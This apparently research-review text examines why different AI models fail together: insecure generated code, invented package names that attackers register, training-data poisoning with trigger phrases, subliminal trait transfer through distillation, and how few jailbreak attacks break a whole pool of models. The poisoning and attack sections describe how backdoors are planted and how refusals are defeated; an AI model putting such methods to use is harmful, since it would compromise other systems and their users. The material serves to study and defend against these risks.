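Public code contains many security flaws, and models that learn from it can reproduce them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable. The models wrote vulnerable code at similar rates and made broadly the same kinds of mistakes. An earlier test of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, used scenarios chosen to be risky and found exploitable flaws in about 40% of the programs it wrote.

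Ghanem attributes the similarity to the models' training data. That is probably part of the explanation, but C also makes some memory errors easy to commit, even for people who have never seen the same code. Similar rates and types of flaw don't show that two models make the same mistake on the same task.

Ghanem proposes a more direct measure for when one model reviews another's code, which is the reviewer's miss rate on the first model's flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. If the reviewer misses 30% of the first model's flaws but only 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the reviewer is much less useful for checking that model's code than its general record suggests.

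### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register the invented name and upload malicious code, which anyone who follows the recommendation will install. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that the hosted commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for the open models. Together, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

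Of these names, 81% were each invented by only one model. Yet the test included several models from each of the GPT, CodeLlama and DeepSeek families, and models in the same family presumably had much of their training data in common. This looks like strong evidence against the idea that shared text produces shared errors.

But counting every name once gives a lot of weight to names that rarely recur. When Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts that had produced an invented name, the same model produced that name again in all ten attempts 43% of the time and in none 39% of the time. If a model doesn't repeat its own mistake, there is little reason to expect another model to make it.

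Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models: two from Anthropic, one each from OpenAI and Google, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. DeepSeek, at 4.8%, was no longer far behind the hosted models. The five models produced 2,282 nonexistent package names, and all five produced 104 of the same ones.

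Those 104 are less than 5% of the invented package names, but they account for 42% of the times the models mentioned one (2,699 of 6,363). The models suggest these shared names most often, which also makes them the most useful to an attacker. One malicious package could reach users of all five models, and someone who switched from a hosted model to DeepSeek would still be exposed.

Chance can't explain this much overlap. If each model had picked 700 names at random from the 2,282, about six would have been on all five lists. Churilov gives two plausible causes. One is shared training text. Online tutorials often call a package by the name programmers use in code, which can differ from the name they need to install it. The machine-learning package scikit-learn, for instance, is "sklearn" in code. The other is that models learn a real naming convention and extend it too far. DeepSeek and OpenAI's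 model had the highest overlap of any pair, at 34% of the names that either invented, but Churilov can't tell which cause was responsible.

An earlier version of the study reported 127 names shared by all five models. That count was higher partly because it included 26 names that the models had used correctly in their code, where the name to import differs from the name to install. Correct answers shared by several models were mistaken for shared errors, as also happens when an exam benchmark has a faulty answer key.

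Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models invented 24.7% of their package names on average. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented almost half of its package names. Giving the models retrieved reference information reduced the average to 11.5%.

Outdated knowledge also contributes to these errors. All 16 models in Spracklen and colleagues' study invented more packages when asked about topics popular in the past year, by about 10% on average. Models with similar training cut-off dates will tend to have this problem with the same new topics. Only 0.17% of the invented Python names had belonged to real packages that were later deleted, so old web pages about such packages explain very little. The names of deleted packages can still be dangerous. Churilov found that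 the newer models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

### Poisoned web pages

In all the cases so far, the shared text was wrong or incomplete by accident. Someone could also put harmful text on the web deliberately, in the hope that developers will train on it. This is called data poisoning.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text an attacker would need to poison a model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

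The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 of these documents to the training data and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total. They measured how unpredictable each model's text became after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

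Previously, researchers usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. If an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, this is more worrying when several developers crawl the same pages. Suppose an attacker publishes 2,500 pages and each developer's filters keep a tenth of them. Each dataset then contains about 250, which could be enough to poison either a small model or a large one. The attacker wouldn't need to publish more pages for each additional developer.

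Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether a real attacker's pages would get through extraction, filtering and duplicate removal. Filters would probably catch many pages of random tokens. A less obvious attack would need pages that look normal, and more complex behaviours might require more documents. The researchers also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters and did not check whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training. In a separate test with another kind of trigger, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

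The number of models an attack reaches would also depend on how developers get their data. Suppose there is a 50% chance that enough of the attack's pages get through any one developer's filters. If three developers filter the web independently, the attack reaches all three 12.5% of the time. If they all train on one public dataset, such as FineWeb, it reaches all three 50% of the time. Sharing a dataset reduces the chance that at least one model is affected from 87.5% to 50%, but it increases the chance that no unaffected model is available as a backup.

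Alrashed and Orabona's way of choosing good text could also help an attacker. They treat a page as more trustworthy if several datasets contain it, and models trained on such pages did well in their tests. But a poisoned page written to pass several common filters could also end up in several datasets, and it would then look trustworthy.

### Do models agree because they learn the same world?

Models may also resemble each other for reasons other than shared text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that capable models become more alike because they are all learning the same reality. If the hypothesis is right, two models could become similar even if their developers used completely different data.

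A model's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes for that input. Huh and colleagues compared representations by checking which inputs each model places close together. If two models each list the ten closest neighbours of a picture, and three pictures are on both lists, the score for that picture is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all inputs. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of image models, although the score reached only 0.16 out of 1.

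"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why different models come to represent data in similar ways: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

Later researchers disagree about how much convergence there is. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Some measures rise with the length of the lists of numbers a model uses to represent inputs, and a model with more layers offers more chances to find a good match. To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs so that the two models' representations no longer corresponded, and used the resulting scores as a baseline. After this correction, similarity in the overall arrangement of inputs mostly stopped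 rising with model size, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained. The neighbour score expected by chance is low anyway, at 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed the overall trend because of how it handles the best match across layers. They consider the question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what models are converging to.

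Even if models converge on the truth, this doesn't explain why they agree on a particular wrong answer. As two models learn more about the world, both should choose the right answer more often, but the truth doesn't determine which wrong option they choose when they fail. Random errors would match much less often than the leaderboard models' errors did. Huh and colleagues expect false statements to become rarer as models grow, provided the training data are varied enough. They expect biases to reflect the data more accurately, not to disappear.

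The hypothesis can explain some shared errors if models learn to represent the same things as similar. Two models that both represent Sydney as similar to Canberra are more likely to name Sydney than Lagos as Australia's capital, even if neither trained on a page containing that mistake. Models could invent package names in the same way, by correctly learning a naming convention and then applying it where it doesn't hold. Training on different pages might not prevent these errors, because the pages would still describe the same cities and conventions.

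One way to separate the explanations is to change the training text and keep the type of model the same. Li and colleagues' experiment with tables did this, and *SmolLM2* (2025) reports a similar comparison. Models trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of school and academic knowledge, while models trained on the same amount of DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. So the choice of text affects what a model gets wrong, even when both datasets are built from the same crawls. But these comparisons used overall scores, which don't show whether two models give the same wrong answers.

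Souly and colleagues kept the poisoned documents the same while varying the size of the model and the amount of clean text, and the same failure appeared each time. This is the clearest evidence that shared text can cause a shared failure, although the text was designed to cause it and the models were all of one general type. For ordinary mistakes, a more informative experiment would train two different architectures on each of two datasets, then compare the four models' wrong answers. If shared text matters most, models trained on the same data should agree on more wrong answers than models with the same architecture.

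## How training on the same models' outputs spreads traits

Two developers can start from different weights and train on different web pages but use the same teacher model. Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is an efficient way to pass on the teacher's skills, but the student may also learn the teacher's mistakes and biases.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

Suppose a teacher answers a question about Australia's capital with probabilities of 70% for Canberra, 25% for Sydney and 5% for Melbourne. A developer who can see these numbers can train the student to match them. At each position in a text, the loss compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary:

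loss = sum over tokens of p(teacher) × (log p(teacher) − log p(student))

The loss is zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does.

The developer can also fine-tune the student on answers the teacher writes, using the ordinary loss of −log p for each token the teacher wrote. Each answer names only one city, but if the teacher answers the question many times, about a quarter of the answers will be Sydney, and a student trained on all of them ends up with roughly the teacher's probabilities.

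Anyone who can use a hosted model can collect its text. Training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities requires access to those probabilities, and the two models' tokens must correspond. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) calculated the loss only over tokens that both tokenizers shared when they paired models from different families. They also used a variant called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position.

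Developers can filter out some of the teacher's mistakes. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek prepared early training data for R1 from another of its models and kept only reasoning that reached the correct final answer. This works well for mathematics because a program can check the answer. Historical claims and medical advice are much harder to check, so mistakes in them are more likely to reach the student.

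### Documented cases

DeepSeek has described how it distilled R1 into smaller models built on Qwen and Llama. It trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version on 800,000 curated examples, according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), which cites the model's documentation.

A distilled model has both a base model and a teacher. An R1-distilled Llama model shares weights with other Llama derivatives and shares a teacher, R1, with the R1-distilled Qwen models. Counting base families shows only its link to Llama.

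Independent developers have done something similar with Claude, Anthropic's hosted model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) lists eight community models fine-tuned on reasoning text attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. Their base models come from five developers and include Nvidia's Nemotron, OpenAI's gpt-oss and several Qwen models. A buyer comparing only the base models would miss that all eight apparently had the same teacher. The evidence is weaker than for R1 because the attribution comes from the data's label rather than from the teacher's developer.

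### What American companies allege

American companies also accuse Chinese developers of distilling their hosted models on a large scale without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month, according to *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Syzov, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

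In a June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen lab of the largest distillation campaign against it so far (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The Trump administration then accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

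The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a 2026 advisory on distillation. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. DeepSeek allegedly used this text to train V3 and R1, and Alibaba allegedly used it to improve Qwen. If this is true, the most widely used open-weight models were trained on text from the same hosted models, which are also the models that people might want them to back up.

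China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers outside government saw no evidence for the claims about Moonshot's model.

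Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate and common method. The dispute is about whether these companies broke the rules and how much output they took. Only the amount matters for correlated failure, because a student model learns the same things from a teacher model's text whether or not its developer had permission to use it.

The published figures don't show how much the student models learned. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which would be plenty for fine-tuning. But nobody outside the companies knows how many of the exchanges became training data. Billions of tokens is very little compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, so any effect would probably come mainly from post-training. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes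 that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation.

### AI-written text in web crawls

A developer can also train on another model's outputs by accident, because people post them online. DeepSeek reports that it pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". It denies deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining. This denial covers only pretraining, and much of what the American agencies allege could have happened later.

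*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model may have learned indirectly from other models through their answers on crawled web pages. Other developers who crawled the same pages could have trained their models on the same answers without knowing it. Such a shared teacher is especially hard to trace because developers who don't know about it can't list it.

Training on other models' outputs may cause some models to misidentify themselves. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports an example in which DeepSeek's R1 answers that OpenAI developed it. R1 could have learned this from web pages or from text that DeepSeek collected on purpose, so the answer is evidence that R1's training data included outputs from OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show how they got there.

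### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In these cases, a developer who read enough of the text could find the trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from text that doesn't mention it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on about 10,000 of these replies without the instruction about cats, and ask it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

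The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. In one experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the student named the cat in 87% of its answers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B. It also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

A smaller experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues repeated, shows that training data can pass on a trait they have little in common with. The teacher is a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones that serve no purpose. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher trains to match only the three extra outputs, using images of random noise. The student learns to recognise digits even though its training included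 no images of them.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain these results. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights. This holds even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose its score on a number task is a + b and its liking for cats is a. Training the teacher to like cats raises both a and its number score by 1. The student trains only to match that number score. Since a and b contribute equally to the score, each rises by 0.5, and so does the student's liking for cats. If another model's liking for cats depended on a third weight that doesn't affect the number score, learning the same numbers would leave that liking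 unchanged.

Separately trained networks use their weights differently, so they are more like the model with the third weight. But the theorem shows only that a shared start is enough for transfer under its conditions, not that transfer requires one.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activity. The student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the training data, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared.

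They argue that the effect doesn't carry over between models because each model represents concepts in its own way. Steering Qwen2.5 with its own vector for a trait made it better at predicting numbers that another copy of Qwen2.5 wrote under the influence of that trait. Steering OLMo 3 with its own vector made it worse at predicting Qwen2.5's numbers. Two versions of OLMo 3, one a reasoning model, did help predict each other's numbers.

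### Do hidden traits cross model families?

If this account is right, hidden traits should spread mainly between models that share weights, while traits visible in the text can spread to any student. Feng and colleagues tested the claim about hidden traits by having a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats write a million lists of numbers, then training both a Qwen and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers. The trait also spread to the Llama student, but very weakly. It named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

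Tang and colleagues ran a larger set of tests on the small research models Pythia and OLMo, some of which differ only in their initial random weights or the order of their training data. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the typical increase for only the runs where this happened, so the average over all runs would be lower.

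| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
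| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits transferred under every condition, so teacher and student don't need to share weights. But transfer was much stronger when they were copies of the same finished model. Transfer between two Pythia models of different sizes was no stronger than between a Pythia and an OLMo model.

The risk of hidden traits therefore seems to depend more on the exact base model than on the base family. A large Qwen model teaching a small one is in the same position as the two sizes of Pythia. The risk is greater when someone trains one fine-tune on the outputs of another from the same base model. If Qwen's derivatives were split evenly among ten separately trained base models, two picked at random would share a base model only about 10% of the time. Actual teachers and students may share one more often, since developers often generate training data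 with the model they already use.

When a student learns from its teacher's probabilities, a trait can spread even between different models because the probabilities can reveal it. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, a preference for bears spread between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The text didn't mention bears, but the teacher's probability for the word "bear" was raised, and the student could copy that. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, though some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model.

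Ordinary sentences can also carry a preference from one model family to another, even after filtering. In one experiment, a teacher model that favoured Catholicism answered everyday questions. A filter removed answers that revealed this preference, but student models from other families still acquired it. Feng and colleagues re-examined the text and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. A stricter AI judge rejected about half of those answers, compared with 2% of the rest. When they generated new text and filtered it with that judge, students trained on it named Catholicism about half as often in one setting, so at least part of the preference had spread through visible content.

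A teacher can also influence a student without writing any of its training text. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers start with existing pairs of better and worse answers. They instruct the teacher to love owls and keep the pairs for which this instruction most increases the teacher's preference for the better answer. Students trained on these pairs write more about owls. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that this also works when the teacher and student come from different model families. This matters for open models because developers often use one model to choose training data for another.

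Subliminal learning also depends on the details of training. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with an opening instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. The trained student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals when given the same instruction, but in only 13.0% when given no instruction, close to the 8.9% before training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of the four models it tested, and none for more complex beliefs, such as that AI is superior to humans.

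Feng and colleagues have shown that full fine-tuning can transfer a trait, though it needs far more data than training an adapter does. Nief and colleagues had earlier concluded that the effect is an artefact of adapters. In a test of a preference for cats, students trained on 25,800 lists of numbers named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest adapter. Full fine-tuning needed a million examples to transfer a preference for dogs. Hobbyists who train adapters may therefore be more exposed to the effect than companies that retrain all the weights.

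Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, but more worrying behaviour can spread the same way. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on lists of numbers picked up this behaviour when trained with adapters, but not with full fine-tuning.

Researchers still know little about hidden transfer in commercial distillation. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested only teachers and students from the same checkpoint and left cross-model distillation to future work. For now, the traits most likely to pass from R1 to a Llama model, or from Claude to a Qwen model, are those in the text itself, including wrong facts, habits of reasoning and ways of answering. CTGT's test is consistent with this, since a gpt-oss model did not acquire DeepSeek's political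 restrictions from text without sensitive Chinese topics.

### How many attacks it takes to break a whole pool

A shared teacher might also leave its students open to the same attacks, as a shared base model can. The usual tests measure how easily an attacker can break one model, or how often an attack on one model works on another. Neither measures how many different attacks someone would need to break a whole group. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure for this, called systemic adversarial robustness, or SAR:

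SAR = (smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a given share of the pool) ÷ (number of models in the pool)

An attack here is one altered version of a harmful request, and it breaks a model if the model gives a harmful answer. If no set of attacks can break the required share, SAR is 1. A low SAR means a few attacks are enough to break that share.

Suppose a pool contains six models, A to F, and an attacker has three attacks:

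| Attack | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | D, E, F |
| 3 | B, C, D, E |

Attacks 1 and 2 together break all six models, so SAR for the whole pool is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Attack 3 alone breaks four models, so SAR for two-thirds of the pool is 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17. In a pool where every attack breaks only one model, these values are 1 and 0.67. An attacker can break every model in either pool, so testing one model at a time could give both pools the same score.

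Finding the smallest set of attacks is too slow for real language models, so the researchers look for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat. In the example, this method picks attack 3 first and then needs both of the others to break A and F, so it uses three attacks where two would do. The published numbers are therefore upper limits on the smallest number of attacks needed. With a pool of eight models, the search could in theory use about three times as many attacks as necessary, even if it found the best attack at every step.

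The researchers tested two main pools on 100 harmful requests. The six-model pool had five Qwen models and one Llama model, while the eight-model pool drew on five developers. They measured each pool before training, after training on R1's text and again after further training on Claude's:

| Mean number of attacks needed to break every model | Before | After R1 text | After Claude text |
|---|---|---|---|
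| Eight-model pool | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight-model pool, SAR | 0.676 | 0.509 | 0.478 |
| Six-model pool | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six-model pool, SAR | 0.543 | 0.512 | 0.288 |

The number fell at every step. R1's text had a larger effect than Claude's on the eight-model pool and a smaller effect on the six-model pool. Breaking half of the six-model pool took about 1.2 attacks even at the start, so this number could hardly fall.

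Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute the decline to distilling from the same leading models. If they are right, an organisation could add models from several developers and get less protection than it expects.

### Whether the shared teacher is to blame

Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken models' refusals, and an attacker can then break them all with fewer attacks, even if their weaknesses are unrelated. Suppose each new attack has a 40% chance of breaking each of eight models, independently of the others. An attacker then needs about 5.8 attacks on average to break all eight at least once. If fine-tuning raises that chance to 50%, the average drops to about 4.4. This 24% drop is almost the same as the 25% drop in the eight-model pool after training on R1's text, although the models in the example share no weaknesses.

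The differences between the pools also partly fit this explanation. The eight models had already been through instruction or reasoning training, so they had probably learned refusals that further training could remove. The six were raw models without safety training, and R1's text lowered their number by only 6%. Lost refusals don't explain the further drop of 44% after training on Claude's text as easily. That drop could reflect a shared weakness, but the training may also have made the models better at answering in general. A raw model that rambles in response to a harmful request doesn't count as broken, but it might once it has learned to give full answers.

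The researchers account for models that give a harmful answer to the original request without any attack. But a model can become more vulnerable to attack long before it starts giving such answers.

Their results for a third pool, of ten small models, are somewhat better evidence of shared weaknesses. During training on R1's text, SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. But SAR can fall faster than individual robustness even without shared weaknesses. In the example with independent attacks, each model's chance of withstanding one attack drops by a sixth, from 60% to 50%, while the number of attacks needed drops by almost a quarter.

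An experiment with image classifiers avoids the problem of refusals. Researchers trained 20 varied classifiers on 240,000 images of handwritten digits, all labeled by a single teacher model. Breaking 85% of the classifiers then took substantially fewer attacks, although each one remained about as hard to break as before. This is good evidence that training can make models' weaknesses more alike without making individual models weaker. But the classifiers shared both the images and the teacher's labels, so either could be the cause.

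The appendix reports the same trend when the language-model tests are repeated with other kinds of attack, but these tests have no control group with different teachers. A suitable control would train two copies of the same pool on the same questions, with the same number of examples. Every model in one copy would learn from the same teacher's answers, while each model in the other would have a different teacher. If SAR fell equally in both, fine-tuning on those questions would be enough to explain the decline. If it fell further in the pool with one teacher, the difference would show how much the shared teacher contributes.

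## Whether open models escape the shared failures of a hosted service

Open models can fail in the same ways when they share weights, web training text or teacher models. A hosted service is the extreme case, because all its users get their answers from the same model. How much those users gain by moving to open models depends on how many different models they move to and which kind of failure they want to avoid.

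### Losing the model and getting a wrong answer

A failure of availability leaves the user without a usable answer, perhaps because the service is down or the company has closed the account. A failure of judgement is an answer that is wrong, biased or dangerous.

A local copy of an open model avoids a hosted service's availability failures, but renting the model from a hosting company offers less protection. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that some companies hosting open models responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of more than a million calls, while others responded slowly to nearly 5% of a smaller number of calls. Some also reported success when the response contained only an error message, which could keep a program from switching to its backup. A user can move the same model to a better host, but it will still give the same wrong answers.

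A local open model errs no more often than usual when it replaces a hosted model during an outage, because the questions are no harder than usual. It may be much more likely to fail on a question that the hosted model has already answered incorrectly.

### Four ways to share a model

The table compares four arrangements for a large group of users, based on the evidence about weights, training text and teachers.

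| What the users run | Wrong answers | Biases | Exploitable weaknesses | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted model | Nearly the same for everyone | The same for everyone | One attack works on everyone until the host blocks it | Outages, changes and repairs reach everyone at once |
| Their own copies of one open model | Nearly the same for everyone | The same for everyone | One attack works on every copy until its operator fixes it | No shared outages, but repairs arrive at different times or never |
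| Different derivatives of one family | Many in common, especially with the same base weights | Similar, though fine-tuning adds and removes some | Some attacks carry over, and safety gaps vary | A repair to the base helps only if the derivative's maker rebuilds it |
| Models from different families | Still more in common than chance predicts | Similar where training text or teachers overlap | Attacks on exact weights carry over less, but shared misconceptions remain | Mostly separate, though models of the same age go out of date together |

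Moving from a hosted model to copies of one open model changes who runs the model but hardly changes its answers. Sampling, instructions and compression make the copies differ a little. But *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, suggests that a model repeats many of its mistakes on similar cases. It posed each question twice, with different documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral's model.

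MortarBench attributes most of these errors to false beliefs, although differences in difficulty could also produce high ratios. Either way, two lenders using the same model on similar applicants should expect many of the same errors, no matter who runs it.

Users who run their own copies of an open model can be worse off than users of a hosted service once someone finds a weakness. A host can repair its model for everyone, while a repair to an open model protects only the copies whose operators install it, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. An attacker can also practise on a private copy, where no company sees the failed attempts.

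Popular models also attract more attacks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attacker who chooses between attacking one user and attacking a model that many users share. Suppose attacking one user is worth 90 after costs. An attack on the shared model gains 10 per user but costs 400 to develop, and the attacker expects to lose 510 from being caught. The shared model is then the better target once it has more than 100 users. If practising on a private copy cuts the expected loss to 110, the threshold drops to 60 users. The paper assumes a single shared provider, so its analysis fits a hosted service best, but the reasoning also applies to a widely copied open model if one attack works on most copies.

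### How much a different family helps

Using different derivatives removes some of this uniformity, and using different families should remove more. Several studies have measured how much less correlated two models' errors are when the models come from different families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026), a method for labelling products in online shops, used 21 judges. Some of its same-family pairs appear to be one model with two prompts, which may explain why it found the largest gap between same-family and cross-family correlations.

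| Error correlation | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| SynthAVE | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, 15 models on MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The correlation was lower across families in every study, but it was never close to zero. Its effect on a group of models is easier to see as an effective number of votes:

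effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. A group made up of the most accurate judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average group of seven. Kohli attributes this to the best judges tending to fail on the same hard questions.

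Programs written by different models also share faults. Ghanem describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program in three programming languages. Variety helped, but many versions still failed together. Tieman and Markou found so little variety among 38 models from 20 providers that they consider this a risk in itself.

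### Twenty firms and one pile of résumés

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows what partial variety can do when people get many chances. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 résumés. In each simulated market, every firm ranks the applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. An applicant is systemically excluded if no firm offers an interview:

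exclusion rate = (applicants outside the top quarter at every firm) ÷ (all applicants)

If all firms use the same model and each interviews 25% of applicants, the same 75% get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms instead rank applicants independently at random, the expected share with no interview is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

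Partial variety removed almost three-quarters of the exclusion that a single model causes, but the remaining rate was about 60 times what independent rankings would give. These 20 firms excluded as many people as between five and six independent rankings would.

The exclusion rate was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company, or when they used each company's latest model, but these differences were small compared with the effect of a single shared model. Across the four arrangements, most of the benefit therefore came from no longer sharing a single model, and much less came from mixing companies. The simulation doesn't test derivatives of one base model, which could be more alike than one company's separately trained models.

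An applicant to 20 firms needs only one to disagree with the others, so small differences between models add up, but someone with a single backup gets only one more chance. With two firms, even fully independent rankings would leave 56% of applicants without an interview.

The exclusion rate also measures agreement rather than error. If 20 firms all ranked applicants perfectly for the same job, they would interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. The 0.3% comes from ranking people at random, which no employer should want. The important figure is how many good applicants miss out because the models share a mistake, and the exclusion rate doesn't measure it.

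### How applicants can gain from a single model

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, argue that monoculture does not leave more people without a job. Each person can accept only one offer, so if 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs and firms keep making offers until the jobs are filled, 500 people miss out whether the firms share one algorithm or use many.

In the model, every applicant has a true value, which firms can only estimate. Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate. Each firm sets a minimum score, and the scores settle at a common level that just fills the jobs. An applicant who reaches it at one firm reaches it at all of them and can choose the one they like best. With separate estimates, many successful applicants reach the minimum at only one or a few firms, so they have less choice. On average, applicants therefore end up at firms they like better under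 monoculture.

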